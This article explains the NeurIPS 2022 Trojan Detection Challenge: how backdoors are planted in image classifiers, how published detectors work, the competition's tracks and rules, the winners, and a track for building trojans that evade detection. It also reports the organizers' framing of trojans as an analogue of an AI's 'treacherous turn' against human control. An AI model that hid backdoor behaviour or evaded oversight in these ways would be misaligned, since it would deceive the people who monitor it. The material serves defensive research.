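# The NeurIPS 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge: Tracks, Winning Entries and Results

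## Trojans in neural networks and how detectors look for them

A neural trojan, or backdoor, is hidden behaviour deliberately planted in a neural network. The network handles ordinary inputs correctly and misbehaves only when the input contains a pattern the attacker chose. In the Trojan Detection Challenge, a competition at the 2022 machine-learning conference NeurIPS, some teams tried to find trojans in small image classifiers and reconstruct their details, while others tried to build trojans that detectors would miss. The organizers' central question, given on the competition's website, Trojan Detection Challenge (2022), was how hard it is to detect hidden functionality when its maker has tried to conceal it.

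Neural trojans are named after the trojan programs of computer security, which pass information to an attacker in the background while the infected computer keeps working well. Jin, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Trojan Attacks and Defenses to Deep Neural Networks*, trace the neural version back to these programs. An attacker can plant a neural trojan by adding doctored examples to the data on which someone else will train a network. The attacker can also train the network themselves, which gives finer control over the result, and publish it in a model-sharing library such as Hugging Face. The competition's trojans followed this second route.

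### A digit classifier with a trojan

MNIST is a standard collection of greyscale images of handwritten digits, each 28 pixels by 28. A network that classifies these images computes ten scores for each one, one per digit, and outputs the digit with the highest score. An attacker could train the network to output "8" whenever a small white square appears in the bottom right corner, whatever digit the image shows. Without the square, the network would still classify a 3 correctly.

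The white square is the trigger, the set of pixels it covers is the trigger mask, and "8" is the target label. This is an all-to-one attack because the trigger forces the same label on images of every class. All the trojans in the competition were all-to-one.

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, built some of the first networks of this kind. They copied some of the training images, added a trigger to the copies, gave them false labels, and trained the network on the mixture. One of their triggers was a single bright pixel in a corner that is dark in every ordinary MNIST image. Each attack was narrower than the "8" example because it made the network misclassify only one digit, always as the same other digit. They tried all 90 such pairs. Error on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points over an honestly trained network, and in some cases it fell. On triggered images,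 the networks failed to give the attacker's chosen label at most 0.09% of the time. A buyer who tests such a network on held-out images won't notice the trojan, because none of those images contains the trigger.

*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) reports figures for the all-to-one version, using an MNIST classifier trained with a 4×4 white square as its trigger. Its attack success rate, the share of triggered images that the network assigns to the target label, was 99.90%. Its accuracy on clean images was 98.54%, against 98.88% for a clean network. An attacker needs both numbers to be high, because a classifier that assigned every image to the target label would have a perfect attack success rate but would be too inaccurate for anyone to deploy.

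A trigger that replaces a small rectangle of the image makes a patch attack. In a blended attack the trigger is a faint pattern spread over the whole image. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis*, cover both with one formula:

x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · ((1 − α) · t + α · x)

Here x is the clean image, t the trigger pattern, m the mask (1 where the trigger acts, 0 elsewhere) and α the transparency. In a patch attack, m is 1 on a few pixels and α is 0, so a pixel of brightness 0.2 under a white patch becomes 1. In a blended attack, m is 1 everywhere and α is high. With α at 0.9, the same pixel moves only from 0.2 to 0.28, which a person would hardly notice. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) introduced the blended attack. With a random-noise pattern as the trigger, 115 poisoned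 training images were enough to push the attack success rate above 97%.

### What the detector may examine

Xu and colleagues classify trojan detection by what the defender inspects. Dataset-level detection searches a training set for poisoned examples. Input-level detection runs alongside a deployed network and flags incoming images that carry a trigger. Model-level detection examines the network itself to decide whether it contains a trojan. Inspecting the dataset is often impossible or useless, because someone who downloads a network rarely gets its training data too, and some attackers alter the weights without poisoning any data. Checking every input takes time for as long as the network is in use, whereas a model-level check happens once, before deployment.

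The competition was about model-level detection. *The Trojan Detection Challenge* (Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2023), the organizers' report, states that a detector receives the network and may also use clean images from the same source as the training data. The detector gets no images that contain the trigger, because only the attacker knows the trigger.

Trying every possible trigger is impractical. A 4×4 patch of black and white pixels has 65,536 possible patterns and 625 possible positions on an MNIST image, so this patch size alone gives about 41 million candidates. Detectors therefore have to rely on indirect signs of a trojan. The organizers used three well-known published detectors as baselines, each of which looks for a different sign.

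### Neural Cleanse: a label that is too easy to reach

Sixteen white pixels are enough to make the trojaned classifier label any digit an "8", which should normally take a large change to the image. Wang and colleagues based Neural Cleanse on this shortcut.

The method begins by treating one label, y, as a possible target label. It then searches for a mask m and a pattern t that make the following sum as small as possible over a set of clean images x:

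ℓ(y, f((1 − m) · x + m · t)) + λ · |m|

The first term measures how far the network f is from outputting y on the altered images. The second is the size of the mask, the sum of its entries, and λ sets how much size counts. Mask entries can take any value between 0 and 1, so the search can use gradient descent, which makes small adjustments that each lower the total. During the search, the method tunes λ so that the network classifies more than 99% of the clean images as y once the pattern is applied. This kind of search is called trigger inversion.

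Neural Cleanse repeats the search for every label and compares the sizes of the resulting masks. In an invented example, the mask for "8" has size 12 and the other nine have sizes 60, 64, 70, 72, 75, 77, 80, 82 and 90. The median size is 73.5. The median of the ten distances from this value is 7.5, which is multiplied by a standard correction factor of 1.4826 to give about 11.1. The mask for "8" is 61.5 below the median size, so its anomaly index is 61.5 / 11.1, or about 5.5. The next smallest mask has an index of 1.2. Any label with an unusually small mask and an index above 2 counts as a target label, so the method classifies the network as trojaned, with "8" as the target.

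Wang and colleagues tested their method on six trojaned networks and their clean counterparts. Every trojaned network had an index above 3, and every clean one stayed below 2. For the MNIST network, the recovered trigger was in the right place and had size 12, compared with 16 for the true square. For a face-recognition network trojaned by another method, the recovered trigger had size 311, compared with 3,481 for the planted one, and appeared in a different part of the image. The search returns the smallest pattern that works, which need not be the one the attacker planted. This hardly affects deciding whether a trojan is present, but it makes the planted trigger much harder to locate.

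The method also depends on the trigger being small. Liu, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *ABS*, tested it on one type of network for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. It caught every trojan whose trigger covered up to 4% of the image, 40% of those with triggers covering 6%, and none with larger triggers. They also found that it could pick out a natural feature of the class, such as an aeroplane's wing, instead of the planted trigger. Liu, Lee and colleagues had built a rival detector, but the weakness follows from the method's design.

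### ABS: one neuron at a time

The rival detector, Artificial Brain Stimulation (ABS), works inside the network. It is named after the practice of applying a current to part of a living brain and observing the effect. Training a network on a trigger tends to leave some neurons that respond strongly to it. Gu and colleagues had already noticed this in their street-sign classifier, where groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer were active only when the trigger was present.

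ABS needs as little as one clean image per class. It runs an image through the network, selects one inner neuron, and holds the other neurons in that layer at their original values. It then tries a range of values for the selected neuron, running the rest of the network each time and recording every label's score. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a neuron has the value 20 on a normal image. Raising it to about 70 produces a sharp peak in the score for "car", while a neighbouring neuron produces no such peak. ABS flags a neuron as suspicious if it raises one label's score far above all others on images of every other class.

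Some benign neurons pass this test too, because they represent a strong natural feature. ABS therefore tries to build a trigger for each of the ten most suspicious neurons. It searches for a small input pattern that raises the neuron's activation while leaving the rest of its layer nearly unchanged. This usually fails for a benign neuron, since any change to the image that affects its activation also affects its neighbours. If the search succeeds, ABS stamps the pattern on held-out clean images and counts how many change to the suspected label. If the count is high, ABS classifies the network as trojaned.

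Liu and colleagues ran ABS on 177 trojaned and 144 clean networks and reported detection rates above 90% in most cases. Clean networks were not always easy to tell from trojaned ones. In a few clean CIFAR-10 networks, the reconstructed "trigger" changed the classification of up to 80% of images. Some of these patterns resembled antlers, which appear in most of the deer photographs. ABS also assumes that a single neuron is enough to raise the target label's score, so Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a trojan that works through a group of interacting neurons could defeat it.

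### MNTD: learning the difference from examples

Neural Cleanse and ABS are each based on a theory of what a trojan does to a network. Meta Neural Trojan Detection (MNTD), by Xu and colleagues, relies much less on such a theory. It uses a classifier, called a meta-network, to label other networks as trojaned or clean.

MNTD starts by training 2,048 clean networks and 2,048 trojaned ones, choosing the mask, pattern, transparency and target label in the earlier formula at random for each trojan. In the competition, the organizers handed out labelled networks, and entrants could not train more. MNTD then feeds the same ten query images to every network and joins each network's outputs into one list. A digit classifier returns ten scores per image, so its list has 100 numbers. A small two-layer network, the meta-classifier, takes the list as input and returns a suspicion score.

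Trojaned and clean networks behave alike on most inputs, so random query images would reveal little. MNTD therefore learns its queries along with the meta-classifier. The suspicion score is differentiable with respect to the query's pixels, so the gradient descent that trains the meta-classifier can also adjust the pixels. The queries start as random noise and become images on which the two groups of networks give different outputs. Preparation took around 14 hours on one graphics card, nearly all of it spent training the example networks. Scoring a new network took under three milliseconds, compared with about a minute for Neural Cleanse.

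MNTD needs only the outputs of the network under test, not its weights. The trojans it is used to detect should at least roughly resemble those it was trained on. Xu and colleagues tested it on trigger shapes and attack methods absent from the training set, and it still performed well.

### AUROC: how to score a detector

All three detectors can rank networks by suspicion. The competition judged such rankings by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen trojaned network gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one.

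AUROC measures how often a detector scores a trojaned network higher than a clean one. Suppose it gives three trojaned networks scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three clean ones 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. The trojaned networks at 0.9 and 0.7 each score higher than all three clean networks, and the one at 0.4 scores higher than two of them. The detector therefore ranks eight of the nine possible pairs correctly, for an AUROC of 88.9%. Guessing gives 50% on average, and 100% means that every trojaned network ranks above every clean one. An AUROC well below 50% is also informative, because reversing the ranking turns 30% into 70%.

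AUROC does not depend on the threshold the defender chooses for flagging a network as trojaned. In the example, the AUROC is 88.9% whether the threshold is 0.65, which flags two of the three trojaned networks and no clean ones, or 0.35, which flags all three and one clean network.

Xu and colleagues compared MNTD with Neural Cleanse by this measure:

| Trojans under test | Neural Cleanse | MNTD |
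|---|---|---|
| MNIST, patch | 92.43% | 99.77% |
| MNIST, blended | 89.94% | 99.99% |
| CIFAR-10, patch | 53.71% | 91.95% |
| CIFAR-10, blended | 57.23% | 95.45% |

Neural Cleanse detected blended trojans on MNIST better than its design would suggest. A pattern mixed in at 10% over all 784 pixels has a mask size of 78, nearly five times that of a 4×4 patch, so it should not register as an unusually small trigger. The search probably found a more compact pattern with the same effect, as it did in the face-recognition network. On CIFAR-10, Neural Cleanse was close to guessing on both kinds of trojan.

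### Why the question was open in 2022

In the years before the competition, detectors often scored above 90%, according to Mazeika and colleagues. *Universal Litmus Patterns Revealing Backdoor Attacks in CNNs* (Kolouri et al., 2020) reported an AUROC close to 100% on MNIST and CIFAR-10, 96% on German traffic signs and 94% on a reduced version of the ImageNet photograph collection. These scores were for standard trojans, which attackers had mostly not designed to evade detection. When Xu and colleagues gave an attacker full knowledge of MNTD, the attacker's trojans evaded it every time. Choosing the meta-classifier's weights at random, so that the attacker could not know them, brought the AUROC back to around 90%.

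In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) gave evidence from cryptography that detection might fail altogether. They consider a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company keeps a secret key that lets it change any application very slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the amount requested, so that the classifier approves it. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm without the key can distinguish the doctored classifier from an honest one. The researchers proved that such backdoors exist in two settings, under standard cryptographic assumptions.

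One proof applies to any classifier when the inspector can only submit inputs and read outputs. The construction uses digital signatures to make it computationally infeasible to find even one input on which the doctored and original classifiers differ. In the other proof, the inspector has access to everything, including the weights and the training data. The dishonest trainer follows the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data and tampers only with its random numbers, and detecting that would require solving a problem that cryptographers believe to be hard. This stronger guarantee covers a much smaller class of models. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters (2026)* points out that it holds for single-layer networks whose weights come from a known random distribution, which excludes ordinary trained networks.

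Later theoretical work has found limits on both detectors and attackers. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) presents backdoors that no algorithm can detect, even with unlimited computing power. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) studied backdoors that enter a network only through the labels of poisoned data. Kaneko proved that a defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can reconstruct the rule that triggers such a backdoor by rerunning the training. This result concerns reconstruction rather than detection, and it assumes the defender already has triggered inputs, which a model-level detector lacks.

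The proofs available in 2022 did not cover the networks that people actually train and share. Those networks have many layers, all their weights are trained, and an inspector can usually read every weight. A trojan in such a network might also respond to a fixed pattern, without using a secret key. The high detection scores did come from networks of this sort, but the trojans in them were mostly not designed to evade detection. Neither the proofs nor the published scores could establish how well detectors would do against trojans that were, and the organizers set out to test this by experiment.

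## How the competition was set up

The organizers wanted to know whether the attacker or the defender has the advantage when the attacker tries to hide a trojan. Researchers at NIST, the US standards agency, had started an earlier trojan detection competition, TrojAI, in 2019, and it went on to cover many domains and tasks. Mazeika and colleagues credit TrojAI with advancing detection, but they thought it was still unclear how difficult the problem was. They put attackers and defenders into one event, with a final round in which the entrants' detectors would be tested on newly built trojans.

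The organizers also had a longer-term motive. On the Trojan Detection Challenge website, they call trojans the closest modern analogue of a "treacherous turn", in which a future AI system cooperates until it has enough power to bypass human control. A trojaned network also behaves normally until its trigger appears, so researchers can use it to study the problem on a small scale. The analogy is loose because an attacker plants a trojan deliberately, while a treacherous turn could happen without anyone planning it.

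### Organizers, funding and turnout

The NeurIPS listing by Mazeika and colleagues names eleven organizers. Mantas Mazeika, Xiaojun Xu, Bo Li and David Forsyth were at the University of Illinois, Dan Hendrycks, Andy Zou and Dawn Song were at the University of California, Berkeley, and Arezoo Rajabi and Radha Poovendran were at the University of Washington. The other two were Sidney Hough of Stanford and Huichen Li. Xu, Huichen Li and Bo Li had helped create MNTD, one of the three baseline detectors, and Song and Bo Li had helped create the blended attack. Organizers could not enter the competition.

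The prize pool was $50,000. According to the Trojan Detection Challenge's *Prizes* page, first place was worth $10,000 in the detection track, $5,000 in each of the other three Primary Round tracks, and $3,000 in the Final Round. Second and third places earned between $500 and $5,000. The organizers also offered $500 awards for the best method that used fewer than 50 training networks and for the best team among those receiving computing credits. They could not send money to Russia, but entrants there could still compete and win the non-monetary prizes, which were a talk at the competition's workshop and co-authorship of the report. Eight of the report's nineteen authors were entrants.

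Mazeika and colleagues thank Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that became Coefficient Giving in November 2025, for the prize fund. In mid-2022, the FTX Future Fund (2022) had listed a $50,000 grant for the same prizes. Good Ventures' *Center for AI Safety* (2023) records Open Philanthropy's grant of $1,433,000 to the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, awarded in February 2023 after the competition had ended. The grant was mainly for a philosophy fellowship, but it also covered prizes for safety competitions at NeurIPS 2022.

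The Center for AI Safety counts the competition among its own past projects. *Cost-effectiveness of professional field-building programs for AI safety research* (2023), written by the center's staff, puts the total budget at about $65,000, including the $50,000 in awards. It estimates that the competition would yield 390 "quality-adjusted research years" per million dollars, compared with 170 from paying a talented scientist to study trojans for a year. A quality-adjusted research year is a year of an average scientist's work, weighted for factors such as relevance to AI safety. The estimate depends on how much entrants changed their later research, and it assumes that everyone except engineers shifted 2% towards trojans. The staff described the model's assumptions as first-pass guesses, so the comparison is weak evidence.

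In total, 193 teams joined the competition. Only 70 of them submitted anything, but those 70 made 1,210 submissions, or about 17 each.

### Two rounds and five tracks

The Primary Round had four tracks, and the Final Round had one. In three of the Primary Round tracks, entrants inspected networks to tell trojaned ones from clean ones, predict a trojan's target label, or predict its trigger mask. In the fourth, they built trojans. The organizers then used a winning method from that track to produce the networks for the Final Round.

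The organizers scored detection by AUROC and target label prediction by accuracy, the share of networks for which the entrant named the right label. They scored trigger masks by intersection over union (IoU), the overlap of the predicted and true masks divided by the area they cover together. In the evasive trojans track, an entry's score was the highest AUROC that any of a fixed set of detectors achieved against it, so lower scores were better.

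| Track | Task | Data | Metric | Training set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trojan detection | Tell trojaned networks from clean ones | 3,000 networks, half of them trojaned | AUROC | 1,000 labelled networks |
| Target label prediction | Name the label the trojan forces | 2,000 trojaned networks | Accuracy | 500 labelled networks |
| Trigger synthesis | Predict the trigger's location and shape | 2,000 trojaned networks, patch attacks only | IoU | 500 networks with their trigger masks |
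| Evasive trojans | Train 200 trojaned networks that detectors miss | 200 clean networks and 200 attack specifications | Highest detector AUROC (lower is better) | Clean networks only |
| Final Round | Detect evasive trojans | 1,000 networks, half of them trojaned | AUROC | None |

In the three inspection tracks, the organizers divided the networks into training, validation and test sets, and gave entrants the answers for the training set only. Entrants could practise on the validation set by submitting predictions and seeing their scores. Prizes depended on test set scores.

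In the evasive trojans track, each attack specification gave a trigger and a target label, and the entrant had to train a network with that trojan. According to the Trojan Detection Challenge's *Tracks* page, the server rejected any entry whose average attack success rate was below 97%. Without a minimum, an entrant could have submitted networks with trojans that barely worked, which would be hard to detect. The server then tested the detectors on the 200 submitted networks and on clean networks that the entrant had never seen.

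The Final Round had no training set, and the organizers expected entrants to reuse their Primary Round detectors unchanged. Mazeika gave two reasons in *Final Round Dataset*, a post on the competition's forum (mmazeika, 2022). The organizers wanted to evaluate existing detectors and to measure how much performance changed when the trojans came from an unfamiliar method. In the Primary Round, the training and test networks came from the same process, an advantage that a defender facing an unknown attacker would not have.

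### The 8,000 networks

A detector takes a whole network as input, so the organizers had to train thousands of networks to make a dataset. The inspection tracks and the Final Round used 8,000: 3,000 for detection, 2,000 each for target labels and triggers, and 1,000 for the Final Round. About 6,000 of these contained trojans. The organizers trained another 600 clean networks for the evasive trojans track, gave entrants 200 of them and kept the rest for scoring.

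The 8,000 networks take up more than 60 gigabytes, or about 7.5 megabytes each, compared with 784 bytes for an uncompressed MNIST image. Mazeika and colleagues point out that a detector must find a pattern that may be subtle in an object far larger than the inputs machine-learning methods usually handle.

The organizers used four standard image collections and three kinds of network:

- **MNIST**, the handwritten digits: convolutional networks with five layers, which pass small filters across the image.
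- **CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100**, small colour photographs in 10 and 100 classes: Wide Residual Networks, which are larger convolutional networks with shortcuts that carry information past some of the layers.
- **GTSRB**, German traffic signs: Vision Transformers, which cut the image into squares and compare each square with all the others.

The networks in the three inspection tracks were split evenly across the four collections, which left few examples of each kind. In the detection track, entrants had about 125 trojaned and 125 clean training networks per collection, a small fraction of the number Xu and colleagues used for MNTD. All the Final Round networks were MNIST classifiers.

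The organizers left out language models because nobody had yet explored hard-to-detect trojans for them. They did not think this reduced the competition's academic value, since other researchers had shown that some detection methods for images also worked on text.

In the detection and target label tracks, half of the trojans were patch attacks and half were blended attacks. The trigger synthesis track had only patch attacks, because a blended trigger has no location to find. The organizers gave each trojan a random trigger pattern and a random target label, and gave each patch its own size and position. A detector therefore could not succeed by memorizing a few triggers from the training set.

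These trojans were harder to detect than the standard ones from the literature. The organizers started from clean networks and trained the trojaned versions to remain similar to clean ones. They also trained for high specificity, so that each trojan would respond only to its exact trigger. A trojan with low specificity is easy to detect because random patterns often activate it. High specificity also made the trigger synthesis task fairer, since entrants were less likely to lose marks for finding a working pattern other than the planted one.

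### The rules and their reasons

The organizers did not allow entrants in the inspection tracks to train additional networks, as MNTD normally requires. A team with many graphics cards could have produced thousands of extra examples, which the organizers considered an unfair advantage. They also offered $100 in computing credits to student teams that could not otherwise have taken part.

The organizers could not monitor what entrants did on their own machines, so they relied on an honour system and then checked the winners' code by hand. To receive a prize, a team had to give the organizers its methods, code and models. The organizers encouraged teams to publish these but did not require it.

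Entrants could inspect every weight in a network, use anything they derived from the trained weights, and combine the training sets of different tracks. They could also use every image in the four collections. The organizers explained in the Trojan Detection Challenge's *FAQ* that they did not consider a limit on clean images especially relevant or realistic.

Entrants were not allowed to exploit accidental traces of how the organizers had produced the files, such as a leftover count of training batches. Such a trace might separate the trojaned networks from the clean ones in this dataset, but it would be easy to remove and would reveal nothing about trojans in general. mmazeika (2022) announced this rule in July 2022, in *Addition to the competition rules & new validation set*, after an entrant found such a loophole in the detection track.

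In August, pavel.pleskov (2022) asked in *Is training on validation set allowed* whether entrants could learn from networks whose labels they did not have. The organizers allowed it and updated the rules. A team could sort the validation or test networks into clusters, or treat its own predictions for them as labels and add them to its training set. Someone checking a single downloaded network has no such group to learn from, so this rule made the task easier than it would often be in practice. The ban on training extra networks made the task harder, because a real defender can train their own.

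Teams could submit to the validation set five times a day, but to the test set only five times in total. With unlimited attempts, a team could have used the scores to fit its method to the test networks. The organizers also kept the test scores private during the test phase. They ranked each team by its best submission.

Enforcing the limit was awkward because CodaLab, the website that hosted the competition, could count submissions only by person. Shortly before the test phase, zhentingwang (2022) asked in *Max submission times for test phase* whether the limit of five submissions applied to each person or each team. Mazeika first answered that it applied to each person, and acknowledged that this slightly favoured large teams. Less than two hours later, Mazeika reversed the decision and announced that the organizers would keep only each team's first five submissions.

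For the Final Round only, the first-place team in the evasive trojans track could appear on the leaderboard but could not win a prize, because the organizers planned to use that team's method to make the trojans.

### Timetable

The competition ran from July to December 2022. These are the main dates, in US time:

- **18 July:** The organizers released the training data and opened the validation phase.
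- **25 July:** They replaced the detection track's validation set to close the loophole.
- **16 October:** The Primary Round's test phase began. It lasted one week.
- **1 November:** The Final Round began.
- **4 November:** The Final Round closed.
- **27 November:** The organizers published the final leaderboards.
- **8 December:** They held an online workshop, with talks by the first-place teams.

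Entrants therefore had about three months to develop their methods for the Primary Round, but only three days to submit to the Final Round. The short window suited the Final Round, which was not intended for developing new detectors, according to the challenge's CodaLab page. The organizers had planned to hold this round from 28 to 31 October, but postponed it by four days because they needed more time to prepare the networks, as Mantas Mazeika explained on the forum.

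### Why the organizers ran an evasion track

A competition to build trojans that detectors miss could help attackers. Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge this concern and compare it to the debate over gain-of-function research, in which biologists make a pathogen more dangerous to study it. They conclude that the academic benefits of careful work on evasion far outweigh the security concerns.

The organizers based part of their case on the history of the field, in which researchers have repeatedly developed defences that neutralized new attacks. They designed the competition for researchers and released resources to help them build on its findings, and they expected this to give some protection in advance. They also restricted the evasive trojans track to small MNIST classifiers so that entrants could explore whether evasion was feasible without putting a harmful trojan into a state-of-the-art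 model.

The restriction to MNIST limited what anyone could do with the submitted networks, but it gave less protection against misuse of the methods, which an attacker might try to adapt to larger networks. The argument from history is also incomplete, because Goldwasser and colleagues have constructed undetectable backdoors, so defenders cannot count on finding a detector for every new attack.

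The organizers' remaining argument applies even if detection fails. If serious and undetectable trojan attacks are possible, they write, it is better to know about them. Defenders can then work out the risks, who could carry out such an attack and how to reduce the damage. For example, a company that learns it cannot reliably inspect a downloaded network can train its own.

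## The detection track: telling trojaned networks from clean ones

In the detection track, entrants gave a suspicion score to each of 1,000 test networks, half of them trojaned. Mazeika and colleagues report that the three winning teams, Exness, QCRI and HRI, ranked these networks almost perfectly, while the three published detectors did only moderately better than guessing.

The 500 trojaned and 500 clean networks form 250,000 trojaned-clean pairs, so each AUROC corresponds to a number of pairs that the detector ranked in the wrong order.

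| Detector | AUROC | Pairs in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|
| Exness | 99.98% | about 50 |
| QCRI | 99.96% | about 100 |
| HRI | 99.5% | about 1,250 |
| Neural Cleanse | 73.7% | about 65,750 |
| MNTD | 63.4% | about 91,500 |
| ABS | 62.9% | about 92,750 |

Exness finished ahead of second-placed QCRI by only 50 correctly ordered pairs, the number misordered when one trojaned network scores below 50 clean ones. HRI's errors were equivalent to ranking two trojaned networks below all the clean ones and a third in the middle of them.

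A defender also has to choose a threshold and needs to know how many clean networks it would flag by mistake. One of the secondary measures on the Trojan Detection Challenge's *Tracks* page was the share of clean networks flagged at a threshold that catches 95% of the trojaned ones. Exness's AUROC, which corresponds to 50 wrong pairs, limits this to at most two of the 500 clean networks. At that threshold the detector misses 25 trojaned networks, and any clean network it flags must have scored higher than all 25, which makes 25 wrong pairs. Catching the last few trojaned networks could produce more false alarms. If one of them scored below 50 clean networks, catching it would mean flagging those 50 as well.

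Just after the test phase closed, amsqr (2022) wrote in the competition forum post *Baseline scores* that some teams were expected to get near-perfect results. Mazeika and colleagues nevertheless call the outcome surprising, given how badly the baselines did. They take it as a sign that a trojan that evades existing detectors may not evade a new one.

### Why the baselines scored so low

The organizers had designed the trojans to be hard to detect, but other things also held the baselines back.

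MNTD had only 250 labelled networks per image dataset to train on, whereas Xu and colleagues used 4,096 when they measured AUROCs above 90%. The trojans also differed, so this comparison doesn't show how much each difference affected the results.

Neural Cleanse needs no example networks, so the small training set did not affect it. Its average AUROC in the four tests by Xu and colleagues was 73.3%, almost the same as in the competition, though the match is partly a coincidence because the competition used other networks and two more image collections. On CIFAR-10, Neural Cleanse was already close to guessing before anyone had tried to make the trojans evasive.

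There is also some doubt about the software. Mantas Mazeika (mmazeika 2022, *Primary Round Concluded*) explained that the organizers had made their own version of Neural Cleanse in PyTorch, a programming library for neural networks, because the original used a different library. They had also adapted ABS, because its PyTorch version worked only on certain kinds of network. They planned to ask the creators of both detectors to check the new versions, but had not done so by 28 October, five days after the test phase ended. An error in either version could have exaggerated the winners' lead. This is less of a concern for MNTD, because three of its creators were among the organizers.

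### The Exness method: statistics of the weights

The winning team consisted of three employees of Exness, an online trading company. Pavel Pleskov builds models to detect fraud, Nikita Benkovich is a data scientist and Roman Smirnov is a machine-learning engineer.

According to Mazeika and colleagues, the team computed simple summary statistics of the weights in each layer, joined these into one list per network, and trained simple regressors on the lists. They did not run any images through the networks. The organizers do not specify in their report which statistics or regressors the team used, so the example below is invented.

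Suppose a layer has six weights: −0.4, −0.1, 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.8. Their mean is 0.1, their standard deviation is about 0.37, the smallest is −0.4 and the largest is 0.8. These four numbers represent the layer. A real layer may have hundreds of thousands of weights, but it still yields four numbers, so a five-layer network yields 20.

The team would then have one such list for every training network, along with a label of 1 for trojaned or 0 for clean. A regressor is a formula that predicts a number, here the label, from the list. The simplest kind multiplies each statistic by a coefficient and adds the results, and training it means finding the coefficients that bring the predictions closest to the labels. The prediction for a new network serves as its suspicion score, which doesn't have to be a probability because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores.

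There are too many raw weights to feed them directly to a regressor. At the usual four bytes per weight, the average network in the competition had nearly two million. A formula with two million coefficients can almost always match 250 labels exactly, even if the labels are random, so a perfect fit on the training networks would be no evidence that it had found a sign of trojans. A formula with 20 coefficients can't do this, so if it fits 250 labels well, it has probably found a real difference between trojaned and clean networks.

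Summary statistics, such as the mean of a layer's weights, also don't depend on the order of the neurons. Swapping two neurons within a layer, along with their connections, moves many weights but doesn't change what the network computes. Networks trained from different random starting weights have no common order, so weights at the same position in two networks don't correspond. Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*, later found that sorting the weights by size raised their linear detector's AUROC from 54% to 87% on the competition's MNIST networks, and from 44% to 90% on its traffic-sign networks.

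### What the winners used elsewhere

Mazeika and colleagues report that the weight statistics performed well on the MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 networks. They do not mention GTSRB, the traffic-sign dataset, whose networks were Vision Transformers rather than convolutional networks. They note that most winning teams used different methods for different datasets, so Exness may well have used another method for GTSRB.

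Exness's AUROC on the traffic-sign networks was at least 99.6%. The test set had about 125 trojaned and 125 clean networks of this kind, which form about 15,625 trojaned-clean pairs. Across the whole test set, Exness ranked only about 50 pairs in the wrong order, or just over 60 if the published score was rounded up. The 99.6% figure assumes the worst case, in which all of these were pairs of traffic-sign networks.

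No public code or written description of the traffic-sign method appears to exist. Exness presented its work at the competition's workshop, where each first-place team had ten minutes, according to NeurIPS's *Descriptions of winning methods* (2022). The organizers released a recording on 4 February 2023, according to the Trojan Detection Challenge's news page.

The team's own account, Exness' *What stands behind winning the Trojan Detection Challenge featured on the NeurIPS* (2022), is an interview with Pleskov that gives no technical details. Pleskov describes three solutions to the main task. The first put the team ahead on the leaderboard, and when competitors caught up, a second restored the lead. Competitors caught up again near the end, and the team developed a third. Pleskov does not say whether any of the three used the weight statistics, and since the members regularly combined their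 solutions, the final entry may have used more than one.

Exness gave the team one working day a week for the competition, and the members also used their free time. They worked on all three inspection tracks at once because progress on one helped with the others. They were still testing a new idea a few hours before the deadline.

All the experiments ran on a computer that Pleskov had built for such competitions and kept on a balcony. On the second-to-last night, a thunderstorm broke and Pleskov ran out to protect the computer. The electricity bill doubled during the competition.

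Pleskov also says that nobody could have solved the problem on a laptop. The weight statistics alone don't seem to explain this, since computing a few averages per layer and fitting a small formula takes very little computing power. The team probably used most of its computing power on something else. Mazeika and colleagues mention that Exness's approach included trigger inversion, but they don't say in which tracks. Trigger inversion takes far more computing power because it runs a separate search for each possible target label.

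Even less is public about the other two winners. Mazeika and colleagues do not describe QCRI's detector. They say that HRI also used trigger inversion, but again do not say whether this was for detection. Neither team appears to have published code or a description of its detection method, although one of them had the second-best score in the track, only about 50 pairs behind the best.

### Accidental traces and the July loophole

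Mazeika and colleagues were surprised that detectors could work directly on the weights, given how many weights a network has. They suggest that it may be hard to plant a trojan without changing the weights substantially, which would help defenders. The organizers had trained the trojaned networks to stay similar to clean ones, but a detectable difference remained.

However, the difference might not come entirely from the trojans. The organizers made each trojaned network by training a clean network further. If the clean networks in the dataset did not get comparable extra training, a detector could partly be detecting the extra training. The competition's rules would have allowed this, since they permitted any feature computed from the trained weights.

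They did ban accidental traces like the one a participant had found in the validation networks in July. On 20 July, two days after the validation phase opened, mmazeika announced the new rule and gave two examples of what it forbade, but did not describe this loophole.

One was a counter in PyTorch's batch normalization layers, which rescale the signals passing through many image classifiers. The counter records how many training batches the layer has processed, and it normally plays no part in classifying an image. If every trojaned network in a set had a count of 30,000 and every clean one had a count of 25,000, a program could get an AUROC of 100% by reading only this number.

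The other example was a difference in Python classes. A class is the code that defines a network's structure, and a saved network can include the name of its class. If the organizers had used one class for the trojaned networks and another for the clean ones, a detector could have told them apart by the class name alone.

Traces like these are easy to erase, but it may be difficult to remove a statistical trace from two million trained weights without damaging the network. Both kinds of trace could still have the same cause, since extra training raises the batch count and also changes the weights.

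On 25 July the organizers replaced the validation set, deleted all earlier submissions from the leaderboard and asked entrants to resubmit. This did not affect the final ranking, which depended only on the test networks.

MNTD's AUROC was nine points lower on the new validation set than on the old one, although Mazeika had expected only a small change. After some tests, the organizers suspected that the new set had harder trojans by chance, since they had drawn the attack specifications at random from a wide range of triggers and target labels. They did not expect this to change the ranking of the methods much.

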